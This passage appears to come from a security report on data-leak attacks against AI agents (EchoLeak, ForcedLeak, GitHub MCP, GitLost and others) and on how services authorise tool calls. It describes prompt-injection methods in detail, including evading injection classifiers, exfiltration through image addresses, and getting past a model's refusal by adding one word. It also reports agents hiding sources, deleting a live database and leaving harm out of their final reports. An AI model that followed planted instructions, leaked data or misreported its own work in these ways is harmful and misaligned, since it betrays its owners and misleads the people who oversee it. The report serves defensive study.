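The assistants on Nx users' computers had a harder task, because malware sent them instructions through the same command line that their owners used. Even a perfect ability to distinguish instructions from data would not have helped. The assistants could only assess whether the request itself seemed acceptable. A developer might have good reason to ask for a list of configuration files, and an assistant that always refused such requests would be less useful.

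The agent made no mistake in the postmark-mcp case. Its owner wanted to send an email, and the agent chose an approved tool and filled in the correct recipient. The tool's developer had arranged for the theft to happen after the agent had done its part.

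## How can an email, web form or public post make an agent leak private data?

An AI agent at Cline probably followed instructions that somebody had planted in the title of a bug report. Researchers have manipulated products from Microsoft, Salesforce and GitHub in a similar way, using an email, a sales enquiry and a public post respectively. In each demonstration, an agent read an outsider's text, fetched private data and sent it somewhere the outsider could read it. The attacks required all three abilities, a combination Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta.

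Nobody is publicly known to have stolen data through any of the flaws described here. Microsoft and Salesforce run their agents as online services, so they can search their own records for signs of an attack. But many GitHub users run agents on their own computers, where no single company can check.

### An email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their company. When an employee asks about a project, Copilot searches the material that employee can open, including emails, stored files, internal websites and Teams chats. It gives the model the most relevant passages along with the question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

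Only employees can use a company's Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email, and Copilot searches the mailbox. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* how Aim Labs, Aim Security's research team, exploited this. The team had a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft.

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to catch messages containing instructions for an AI. The researchers worded it as instructions to the employee and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Business email often asks people to look something up or put together a list, so a filter strict enough to block this email would also block many ordinary ones. Ravia adds that developers have few good examples of real attacks for training such filters.

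Copilot also had to retrieve the email, which it would do only if the text seemed relevant to an employee's question. Search systems like Copilot's often split long documents into pieces and compare each piece with the question, so the researchers wrote a long email with many headings, on subjects such as joining the company or taking leave, and repeated the instructions under each one. If an employee asked about any of those subjects, Copilot could retrieve a piece of the email. Ravia did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but the method succeeded on various topics in the team's tests.

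Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or follow a link. The attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot something close enough to one of the headings.

Once Copilot had read the email, the planted instructions directed it to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, so the attacker did not need to know what the company had. The context could include documents Copilot had just retrieved, earlier messages in the chat and details such as the employee's name. The attack could take only what was in the context at that moment, which is much less than the company's files hold. An email to a finance director would therefore probably have yielded more valuable data than one to a new recruit.

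### How the data got past Copilot's safeguards

Copilot could not send an email by itself, but it could write a web address in its answer. When a browser opens an address, it normally sends the server everything after the site's name. An attacker who owns the server can therefore read any data Copilot has added to the end of the address.

Microsoft had anticipated this, and Copilot deleted links to outside websites from its answers. But the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, a simple formatting language. It missed links with the address on a separate line, which Markdown also allows. An employee would still have had to click on one, so the researchers had Copilot insert an image instead, because browsers load images automatically.

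The browser also let the Copilot page load images only from a list of approved sites. The list included many Microsoft services but not the researchers' server. Aim Labs first found a way through SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but this worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. Aim Labs then found a Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received. The browser made a permitted request to Teams, and Teams fetched the researchers' address, which contained the stolen data.

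The email also asked the recipient never to mention it, for compliance reasons. Copilot followed this instruction too and left the email out of its cited sources. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or image.

Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more powerful program to open files for it, which is very close to Hardy's confused deputy. He proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where text from outside an organisation makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. The term is useful because it describes something a defender could look for. Detecting that an email is malicious may be hard, but the system already identifies which emails came from outside.

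Microsoft put a fix on its servers in May 2025, about four months after the report, and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft changed Copilot to remove images and separately written links from outside content, and that it reportedly added options for keeping outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. The second change does more to separate strangers' text from private documents, but it makes Copilot less useful to anyone who needs answers about email from their own customers.

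Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The product was real and the leak worked, but their timeline lists no malicious use. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers were affected, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports the same assurance. Outsiders cannot check Microsoft's records, though no victim has come forward.

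A year later, researchers at the security firm Varonis found another way to get data out of the enterprise version. The attack, described in *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026), needed one click from the employee. It combined two older kinds of web flaw with a newer one, parameter-to-prompt injection, in which part of a web address becomes part of the model's prompt. The attack could expose login codes, emails, meeting details and private files. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak had evidently not removed the broader weakness.

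### Web forms that business agents read

Many companies have a website form for people who want to talk to the sales team. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature stores each submission as a lead, the record of a possible customer. Some of these companies also use Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, to help staff handle the leads. These agents read text from strangers and can also look things up in the customer database.

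Noma Security, a firm that sells protection for AI systems, reported a flaw it named ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to Dataconomy, the attacker enters instructions in the description field of a web form for sales leads. The field is meant for comments, so it accepts almost any text. The instructions have no effect until an employee asks the agent about the lead, which may be days later.

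The agent then reads the description, follows the instructions and gathers other customer data. As with Copilot, the agent could leak the data by putting it in the address of an image. Nudge Security, another security vendor, advises companies to search recent leads for text that asks for such images.

Salesforce's list of trusted websites should have blocked the request, but one of the domains on it had expired. Anyone who registered that domain could have received whatever agents sent there. EchoLeak got around a similar list by using a genuine Microsoft service that forwarded requests. In both cases the software checked the site's name but not who would receive the data.

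Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. The published accounts describe what attackers could have taken but do not identify any victims. Salesforce Ben, a site for people who work with Salesforce, warned that any organisation using Agentforce with Web-to-Lead might have been affected, though an organisation could have used both products without ever receiving a malicious form.

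### Why did the form attack come back?

Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing its list of trusted addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. The company told Salesforce Ben that its patches stopped agents from sending output to untrusted web addresses.

Noma blamed poor "context validation", "overly permissive AI model behavior" and a way around the browser's security policy (Paganini, 2025, *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*). Salesforce's patches dealt with the last of these, which made it harder for data to leave by one route, but an agent could still treat a stranger's comment as an instruction.

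In April 2026, Capsule Security showed that instructions in a public lead form could still make an agent leak customer data. Anyone could fill in the form without logging in. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the agent treated the instructions as trusted and returned the data by email. Restricting the web addresses the agent could contact would not have helped, because it sent the data with an email tool that its owner had given it.

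Capsule found much the same problem in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. The attacker's text arrived through a SharePoint form. The agent read the submission, retrieved customer data through its connected tools and emailed it to an address the attacker had chosen. Capsule named this flaw ShareLeak and the Salesforce one PipeLeak.

Capsule reported ShareLeak to Microsoft on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January. The news site Claw Times writes that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", which may be right, but the evidence is weak. Security Boulevard describes both flaws as patched, and Claw Times gets the patch's age wrong, calling it four months old when it was three. Capsule's test certainly got data out of the product at some point, but it is less clear whether the same test would have worked after the patch.

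Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described". It also began requiring, by default, that a person confirm an agent's email actions. This goes further than the ForcedLeak patch because a person has a chance to stop an unsuitable message, whatever text led to it. An employee should be able to see an unfamiliar recipient in the agent's email, which was impossible with the blind copies that postmark-mcp added. But an employee who approves dozens of routine emails a day may not look closely at each one.

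Salesforce described the route by which data left as "configuration-specific", according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). A customer could have built an agent without an email tool, but answering leads is an obvious use for the agent, and that is hard to do without sending messages. Companies also put forms on their websites so that strangers will fill them in. The attack therefore used features that many customers would have had good reason to turn on.

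No real theft through either form is known. The exploitation that published reports describe was Capsule's own testing.

### Public issues and private code on GitHub

Developers often keep their projects in both public and private repositories on GitHub. Anyone can open an issue on a typical public repository, but only people the owner has invited can see a private one. An AI agent connected to the owner's account may be able to read both.

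The best-known demonstration is the exploit against GitHub's own MCP server that Willison described. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) details the test. The researchers created an account with several private repositories and a public one containing a Pacman game. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application and opened a malicious issue in the public repository.

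The account's owner then asked the agent to look at the open issues in the public repository. Claude read the planted issue, which asked for information about the game's author, and searched the private repositories for it. It then put what it found in a pull request, which is a proposed change, to the public game. Anyone could now read the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary, all of which were test data.

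Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. In this test, an attentive owner could have wondered why a question about a Pacman game needed access to private repositories. But the researchers told DevClass (*Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*) that they suspect many users choose "always allow". An owner who had done so might not look at the calls at all.

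Invariant found no error in the server's code. Each tool worked correctly, and the owner had permission to use it on every repository involved, so GitHub alone could not fix the problem by changing the server. akhilesharora's *Exfil through an approved tool* points out that a security product that checks only tool names would have let the whole sequence through. A developer might want an agent to read an issue, read a file or open a pull request. The leak came from doing these in that order across a public and a private repository.

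Invariant suggested limiting agents to one repository per session. This would have stopped the test as soon as Claude left the game's repository, but it would also prevent legitimate work that spans two projects. Invariant was selling software that could enforce such rules, so it had an interest in recommending them. It also argued that safer models would not be enough, since Claude 4 Opus failed the test despite being new and having extensive safety training. Newer models may do better, although researchers succeeded against another GitHub agent more than a year later.

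akhilesharora looked for a direct response from GitHub and found none. A user had filed a report in August 2025 showing how to reproduce the problem, and it went stale without an official reply. That same month, though, GitHub (2025) added a feature to its MCP server that checks data moving to and from public repositories for passwords and keys. GitHub explained that issues and other public content could contain instructions for agents, so it clearly had this type of attack in mind.

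The feature would stop many of the most damaging leaks, because a working key can give access to other systems. It would probably not have stopped Invariant's demonstration, which leaked a salary and a plan to move abroad, since neither can be told apart from ordinary text by its format.

After Invariant's disclosure, Maple wrote in *The Dark Side of "Just Hooking Up" AI Agents to GitHub* that there was no known active attack of this kind. No confirmed theft through the GitHub MCP server has since become public.

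### GitLost and GitHub's Agentic Workflows

In February 2026 GitHub released a preview of Agentic Workflows, which let a project's owner describe an automated job in ordinary language for an AI agent to carry out. The agent can run on Claude or GitHub Copilot. A typical job is to read each new issue and post a reply, much as Cline's agent did.

Noma, which reported ForcedLeak, tested such a job that summer. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when an issue was assigned to someone. The agent read the issue's title and text and could reply with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

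The researchers opened an issue that looked like a note from a head of sales after a customer meeting. Its requests included the contents of README files, the introductory documents that most projects have. GitHub's automation assigned the issue, and that assignment started the workflow. The agent fetched a README from a public repository and another from a private one, then posted both in a public comment. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) notes that the issue also named a third repository, which had no README.

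GitHub had built in safeguards against this, and the model at first refused the request. After several attempts, the researchers found that it complied when they added one linking word at the start. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) explains that the model then treated the request as a continuation of its existing task. An attacker could have made the same attempts, since opening another issue is free.

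In Invariant's test, an owner was present, at least in principle, to ask the first question and approve each call. Noma's workflow ran unattended, so the attacker did not need anyone to prompt the agent, but did need the organisation to have a workflow with the right trigger and enough access. An outsider cannot normally assign issues in somebody else's repository, so this version also needed automation that would assign them. Levi writes that other triggers worked as well.

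Noma used its own repositories and leaked only its own files. In September, *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* (Cross, 2026) reported no confirmed use of GitLost by real attackers.

### A design flaw or a bad configuration?

Noma called GitLost a critical vulnerability in Agentic Workflows, while Expert Insights described the workflow as misconfigured. In its published guidance, GitHub had already advised users to give agents as little access as possible. It also recommended that agents pass their proposed output to a separate job with its own narrow permissions instead of making changes directly.

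That separation helps when an agent tries to do something outside its job, such as changing code. But this agent published the private text in a comment, and posting comments was its job. A separate step with permission to comment could also publish that text unless something checked the comment's contents.

Noma proposed that GitHub add a note to its documentation warning teams about keys shared between repositories. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reported shortly after the disclosure that GitHub had not added the note and had not answered questions from the news site The Register. Forkast writes that GitHub later updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration, but did not issue a security advisory or a public statement.

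Noma believes the design flaw remains, according to Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*. Levi told SC Media for *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows* that the danger lay in a mismatch between an agent's permissions and the source of its inputs. If a workflow reads public issues and can also read private repositories, anyone who can open an issue has some chance of reading those repositories too.

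GitHub has a reasonable case for treating this as a configuration issue. The workflow could leak an organisation's private code only if somebody had given it access to the private repository. Owners can have legitimate reasons to grant that access, as when a bug in a public program comes from a private component. GitHub cannot tell from the setting alone whether an owner has thought about the risk.

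But documentation protects only people who read it and recognise their own workflow in it. The model also could not reliably separate a stranger's request from the owner's, so the weakness is more than a bad setting. Levi accepts that filtering will not solve this and recommends isolation, reviewed output and narrow credentials. He and GitHub both want owners to restrict the agent's access, so they disagree less than the word "critical" suggests. They differ mainly on how much of that work the product should do for owners.

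GitHub made Agentic Workflows available to everyone on 28 October 2026, according to Rojas's *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026). The release covers free accounts and paying organisations. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that agents are read-only by default and that separate jobs make any changes. These protections do not apply to custom jobs or to workflows whose owners grant direct write permission.

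A read-only default is a sensible precaution against an attack like the one on Cline, in which the agent could run commands. It offers less protection against GitLost, where the agent only had to read a file and use the comment tool it already had. An owner who gives a public-facing workflow access to private repositories could still recreate the conditions of Noma's test.

### Databases, ChatGPT and a forged click

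Trend Micro's "return-to-tool" research describes how an attacker can target agents that query databases. The attacker plants text in a record, such as a customer's comment, where it can remain for a long time until an agent retrieves it while answering an unrelated question. The agent may then use its other tools on the attacker's behalf. The attack resembles ForcedLeak, but the text can be in any stored record, not just one submitted through a sales form.

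ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that the security firm Radware published in January 2026, got around an earlier fix. Radware had previously made ChatGPT read a planted email and add private data to a web address. OpenAI responded by preventing ChatGPT from altering the addresses it opened. In ZombieAgent, the planted text supplied a finished address for each letter or digit, so ChatGPT could spell out the private data by opening the addresses in the right order, without altering any. OpenAI fixed this in December 2025.

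The flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, let another extension in the same browser forge a user's click, without relying on text in a web page. Users click to give an agent commands or approve its actions, so a forged click can make an attacker's request look like the user's own. The malware in Nx had a similar effect by entering its request where a developer would type one.

All three are researchers' findings, with no known theft behind them.

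### What the severity scores leave out

Security teams often rank flaws with CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how easy an attack is and how much harm it could do. It does not measure whether anyone has carried out the attack. Many also follow the public catalogue of CVE numbers, which identify known flaws in particular products.

| Finding | Made public | Severity | Vendor's main response | Source |
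|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP demonstration | May 2025 | No score or CVE | Later added a check for passwords and keys | akhilesharora and GitHub |
| EchoLeak | June 2025 | 9.3, critical (CVE-2025-32711) | Fixed Copilot on its own servers | The Hacker News |
| ForcedLeak | September 2025 | 9.4, from Noma | Enforced trusted addresses and secured the expired domain | Infosecurity Magazine |
| ShareLeak | April 2026 | 7.5, from Microsoft (CVE-2026-21520) | Patched Copilot Studio | Claw Times |
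| PipeLeak | April 2026 | No score reported | Fixed the reported scenario and required confirmation for emails | Claw Times |
| GitLost | July 2026 | "Critical" according to Noma; no CVE | Changed its documentation | Forkast |

The scores are hard to compare because different organisations gave them. Microsoft rated the two flaws in its own products, while Noma rated ForcedLeak, which it had discovered. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, the ForcedLeak score started at 9.1 and later rose to 9.4. Noma benefits when its discoveries sound serious, whereas vendors usually benefit when flaws in their products sound minor. Even so, Microsoft gave EchoLeak almost the same score as Noma gave ForcedLeak.

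The underlying problem may well be unaddressed, as Forkast infers from GitLost's lack of a CVE, but a CVE would not show that it had been addressed. EchoLeak had one, and Varonis still found another way to take data from Copilot a year later.

GitLost has no CVE number, though one would have been more useful to GitHub's customers than EchoLeak's was to Microsoft's. Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak when it appeared in the CVE catalogue in June 2025, so its customers had nothing left to do. GitHub's customers could have prevented GitLost by changing their own workflows, but a company that watched only the catalogue would not have learned of it.

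## What did the incidents have in common?

Each incident in the table below involved a credential, a login session or a built-in power that some service accepted as genuine. This is close to true by definition, because nobody can misuse an agent's access unless the agent has some. Any of the other six factors could have been absent, so they are more informative.

The last four rows are researchers' demonstrations. A "yes" under "check missing" means there was no effective check on whether the particular action suited the task or the person asking for it.

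| Incident | Valid credential | More access than the task needed | Attacker's words reached a model | A way to send data out | Agent's authority used for someone without it | Check missing or failed | Secrets in free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vercel | Probably | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Mittwald | Yes | Unclear | None known | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
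| Airbyte | Yes | Unclear | None known | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Instagram | Yes, the assistant's | No | Yes | Yes, a reset link | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cline | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nx | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| postmark-mcp | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| EchoLeak | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Salesforce form attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
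| GitHub MCP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| GitLost | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the agents had more access than their tasks required. The clear exceptions are Instagram's assistant and the fake Postmark tool, where the harm came from permissions the products needed. An assistant for people locked out of their accounts has to be able to start a password reset, and an email tool has to be able to send email.

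An attacker's words reached a model in all four demonstrations but in only three of the other eight cases, and at Cline this is an inference. The role of the agent's authority also varied. At Drift, Vercel and Mittwald, attackers stole a credential and used it themselves. Instagram's assistant carried out the attacker's request itself, as Hardy's confused deputy must. The malware in Nx gained no authority from the AI assistants, because it was already running with the developer's permissions.

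Secrets in free text made the Drift theft worse but were not a common cause. Cloudflare did not ask customers to put credentials in support cases, and no permission setting marked the cases that contained them. Its staff had to write tools to scan for known token formats and unusually random strings. At Cline and Airbyte, the attackers took credentials from places meant to hold them.

Most rows list a missing check, but this is partly hindsight, since after any theft someone can describe a check that would have stopped it. The Instagram case is stronger evidence because Meta intended its system to compare the email addresses, and the comparison failed.

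### What happens when one factor is removed?

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported agent incidents offline with invented data. Almost every rebuild had a matching version that lacked only the feature the original report had blamed. Comparing the two versions tests more directly whether that feature caused the harm, which a list of shared features cannot show.

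In one case, from July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit accidentally deleted a customer's live database. The report attributed the accident to the agent's development work sharing a database with the live site. In a reconstruction of the accident, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the live records remained intact in all 15 sessions.

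Across the rebuilds, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions, and in at most 1% once the researchers removed the feature blamed for each incident. The choice of model explained 2% of the variation in how often harm occurred, while differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75%. These results suggest that an agent's surroundings affect the risk of harm more than which current model it runs on, though a simulation can misstate the risk of a real product.

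Malicious or altered add-ons were the most dangerous feature. They led to harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, depending on the model, compared with 0% to 28% for instructions planted in content. Two of the 13 add-on rebuilds used a mail server that copied every message, much as postmark-mcp did, so any email the agent sent in those two counted as harm, however careful the model was.

### The lethal trifecta

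Willison defines the lethal trifecta as the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of the three stops data theft through planted text.

An agent can easily acquire all three, since a mailbox alone supplies the first two. Willison lists flaws that allow this kind of theft in products going back to ChatGPT in April 2023. He worries most about people who combine tools from different vendors, because no single vendor can protect them from the combination.

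EchoLeak, the Salesforce form attacks and both GitHub demonstrations fit the pattern completely. Such attacks work less well on newer models, at least in their published form. Wang and colleagues rebuilt twelve of them, including EchoLeak, ForcedLeak and the GitHub MCP demonstration, and the five current models they tested caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions.

That figure probably makes current models look safer than they are, because some rebuilds left out details of the real products, such as a chat window that loads images automatically. Later rounds tested eight of the attacks with some of these details restored. Between zero and four of the eight succeeded against each current model, and five succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini, an older model.

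Cline's agent fits the trifecta less neatly. It read strangers' text and could contact the outside world, but as Willison (2026) observed, only the shared cache connected it to the publishing secrets. Cline's build system as a whole had all three elements.

The remaining cases lack at least one part. In the Nx case, the malware entered its request as if it were the user and uploaded the files itself. The fake Postmark tool had access to private data and a way to send it out, but it contained malicious code, so it did not need to deceive a model. No one has shown that a model was deceived in the thefts at Drift, Vercel, Mittwald or Airbyte. At Instagram, the attacker was the user and wanted control of an account rather than anything the assistant could read.

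Willison was describing how planted text leads to stolen data, so none of this refutes him. But a company could remove the trifecta from every agent it runs and still have records stolen the way Drift's customers did.

Others have widened the third condition to include actions. *ASTELD* (2026) describes a version, which it attributes to Microsoft, in which the agent can "communicate with and act upon external services". An attacker could then make the agent install software, or alter its saved memory so that the attack survives a restart. This version fits the Cline incident better, since the planted title contained an instruction to install a package.

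*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) separates harmful injections that send private data to the wrong place from those that trigger a capability the agent should not have used. Both kinds are common in Wang and colleagues' collection, where 44 of the 76 prompt injections that researchers demonstrated disclosed data and 27 changed systems without authorisation. The trifecta is a poor test for harmful changes, because an agent can delete a database without reading anything private or sending anything out.

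### Did every breach come through an authorised tool?

In GitLost and the later Salesforce form attack, the agents published or emailed private data with tools their owners had given them. EchoLeak also depended on ordinary bugs, including a filter that missed one way of writing links. The fake Postmark tool was authorised too, although the people who installed it had not agreed to let it send blind copies of their emails.

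In the Drift incident, an authorised connection was only the last step of an intrusion that had begun months earlier at Salesloft. The Cline attack ended with the use of a genuine publishing token, which the agent never held. At Vercel, the AI tool's connection came after the break-in at Context.ai and before the intruder moved through Vercel's own systems.

Describing a breach as coming through an "authorised tool" can also obscure a software fault. Meta says the assistant passed on a request that other software should have rejected. Mittwald's server had a flaw that exposed its customers' session tokens. Before any AI assistant was involved, the Nx attacker got the project's publishing token from a script that ran a title as a command. At Airbyte, one of the two weaknesses was a feature that could reach the internal network.

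These differences determine who could have prevented the loss. Cloudflare could have limited which records Drift could read, but only Salesloft could have secured its own GitHub account. Instagram's users could turn on two-factor authentication, but they could not repair the recovery system.

Broad categories can make such cases look more alike than they are. *aiAuthZ* (2026) classes seven of the 11 cases in the research collection *Agents of Chaos* as failures of identity or authorisation. In these cases, something the agent trusted led it to take an action that no authorised person had requested. The paper also cites several real incidents as evidence of the same kinds of failure, including tampered copies of LiteLLM that people downloaded about 47,000 times in three hours. But tampered software can do harm on a victim's computer even if no agent calls a tool.

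### How long did each abuse last, and who noticed?

| Case | Duration | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Drift, at Cloudflare | Nearly 11 days from the first login to the warning | Salesforce and Salesloft |
| Instagram | 44 days | Meta, on the day the method spread on Telegram |
| Vercel and Context.ai | Context.ai found the March intrusion but recognised the likely token theft only in April | Vercel |
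| Cline, from the planted title to the cancelled token | 20 days | Khan, then StepSecurity |
| Cline, the unauthorised release alone | About eight hours | StepSecurity, after 14 minutes |
| postmark-mcp | About eight days | Koi |
| Airbyte | Less than a day from the first probing to a declared incident | Airbyte's staff |
| Meta "Sev 1" exposure | About two hours | Meta contained it |

The durations are not fully comparable. Cloudflare's duration covers the time before anyone told the company, and the main export took less than four minutes of that time. Airbyte's staff reacted fastest to an intruder, but nine days later the attacker could still use access from the same intrusion to publish tampered software. No attacker was trying to hide the Meta exposure.

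The people whose data was at risk waited longer to be told. Cloudflare notified its customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export. The Maine Attorney General lists 19 June as the date of Meta's notice to Instagram users, nine weeks after the abuse began, though Whittaker reports that some users had received password-reset notices in early June.

Outsiders raised several of the alarms, and they were most effective where the evidence was public. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records that StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the unauthorised version of Cline at 11:40 UTC. The system could do this because npm is a public registry. Nobody outside Salesforce and its customers could have monitored the Drift queries this way.

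Khan noticed signs of tampering at Cline even earlier because a routine clean-up step in some build jobs had failed without producing any output, which he says is extremely rare in a legitimate job. Cline's staff had access to the same build records.

### Why did the logs raise no alarm?

The logs often held enough evidence to reconstruct a theft afterwards, as Larsen and colleagues found for Drift. Cloudflare's list of traces includes a program using the name "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", which is unusual for a website chatbot. But such a name could serve as a warning only if somebody was watching for it.

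Cloudflare also points out that companies can struggle to log traffic between two outside parties. The Drift intruder sent requests from rented servers to Salesforce, so none of the traffic had to cross Cloudflare's network, where its staff might have monitored it.

Even with complete logs, automated monitoring can miss a theft that uses permitted actions. Zhang and Jiang point out that a tool monitor, like an MCP server, receives a call but not the reason for it. A filter for personal data can recognise a card number, but not a paragraph that is confidential only because of what it discusses. Software that looks for unusual behaviour needs a record of normal behaviour, which a newly installed agent does not have.

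In tests by Zhang and Jiang, their own safety system stopped all 176 requests in a benchmark of openly criminal requests, but only 4 of 27 attacks that used planted text to try to turn an agent against its owner. It missed, for example, payments of a plausible amount to the wrong person, because it had no information about whom the user meant to pay.

The score was low partly because the rules were written for other tools. A general-purpose model that Zhang and Jiang used as a classifier still caught only 59.3% of the planted attacks.

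A log may also fail to show what kind of attack took place. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) points out that planted text, altered memory, a malicious add-on and a backdoor trained into the model can all leave the same record of tool calls. To tell them apart, investigators need other evidence, such as the text the agent read and the exact version of each tool.

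The agent's own report is unreliable. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the final message omitted or denied the harm in 18 of GPT-5.6-luna's 49 harmful sessions and 77 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's 136. An owner who reads only the final message could easily believe that the task went well.

### Which incidents become public?

Most researchers' demonstrations use prompt injection, but it is rare in the public record of actual harm. Wang and colleagues collected 199 agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the 89 demonstrations on real products, 76 used prompt injection, compared with only two of the 72 incidents that caused harm outside a test. Sixty-two of those 72 had no attacker. Data loss was the most common harm among them, often because an agent had acted on the wrong file or database.

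This may mean that criminals seldom succeed with prompt injection. It could equally mean that victims seldom notice, since a copied database is less obvious than a deleted one. The count also excludes thefts like the one at Drift, because Wang and colleagues included only incidents in which an agent chose the harmful action itself. It therefore doesn't measure how often attackers misuse agents' credentials.

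Researchers look for attacks they can demonstrate on well-known products, and security firms have a commercial reason to publish them. Other flaws never become public. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) notes that vendors may fix a problem quietly and that attackers may go undetected.

Breach laws make a different set of cases public, because they mainly cover personal information. Meta's notice to Maine disclosed the number of affected Instagram users. If an agent leaked one company's product plans to a competitor, the company might have no similar duty to report it.

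Rules made specifically for AI have added little to the public record so far. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most severe events, and it does not provide for public disclosure either.

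Incident databases fill some of the gap with news stories. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that this over-represents large, English-speaking organisations. Media attention can also inflate the counts, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says under-reporting is probably a much larger problem. A theft from a supplier with hundreds of customers is more likely to reach the news, because any of them may disclose it. This may partly explain Drift's prominence.

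The details in public records can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of the 253 reports they first gathered, usually fixing a number, a date or the name of a model. Two reports conflicted with their own sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. People also tend to repeat uncertain figures as fact. SC Media wrote that the Drift attack "affected" more than 700 organisations, although Google's analyst had called them "potentially impacted".

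Wang and colleagues found 63 incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Most of the increase came from incidents without an attacker, which rose from 13 to 77, while those with one rose from 50 to 59. The increase is hard to interpret because, as Mengesha and colleagues caution, any such count depends not only on how often harm occurs but also on how many systems are in use and how willing people are to report it. Agents may have become more accident-prone, but the count could also have risen because more companies were using them or because journalists had become more interested in their mistakes.

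## Why does a valid login not settle whether a tool call is allowed?

In nearly all of these incidents, a service accepted a genuine credential and did what the caller asked. But whether a call should be allowed also depends on what the agent is working on and for whom, and the service usually receives very little of that information.

### The parts of a tool call

In an invented example, a company's AI support agent can read all 100,000 of its customers' cases and send email. A support worker asks the agent to answer case 7031, in which a customer cannot download an invoice. The agent's first tool call fetches the case from a helpdesk system that another firm runs.

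Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents, list seven parts of such a call. One is the chain of principals, meaning the people, organisations and programs whose authority the call depends on. The table applies their list to the agent's first call and shows what information the helpdesk gets from the request and an ordinary OAuth token.

| Part of the call | In this example | Does the helpdesk receive it? |
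|---|---|---|
| Chain of principals | The worker, the company and the agent | Partly: the application, and usually the account that approved it |
| Operation | Read | Yes |
| Target | Case 7031 | Yes |
| Arguments | The case number and the fields to return | Yes |
| Delegated scope | Read cases, send email | Yes, but only as general types of operation |
| Context | The first step in answering case 7031 | Only the time of the request |
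| Origin of the text that prompted the call | The worker's message | No |

The helpdesk can see which action the agent requests, but not the reason for it. A scope for sending email does not specify the permitted recipients, and a scope for reading files does not limit how often the agent may read them or expire when the task ends.

Some information is lost before the request is sent. If the whole support team shares one connection, the helpdesk cannot identify which worker sent a request. More can be lost when one agent passes part of a job to another. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, but leaves out that the user asked only for a summary. The payment service then receives a valid credential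 and makes the payment.

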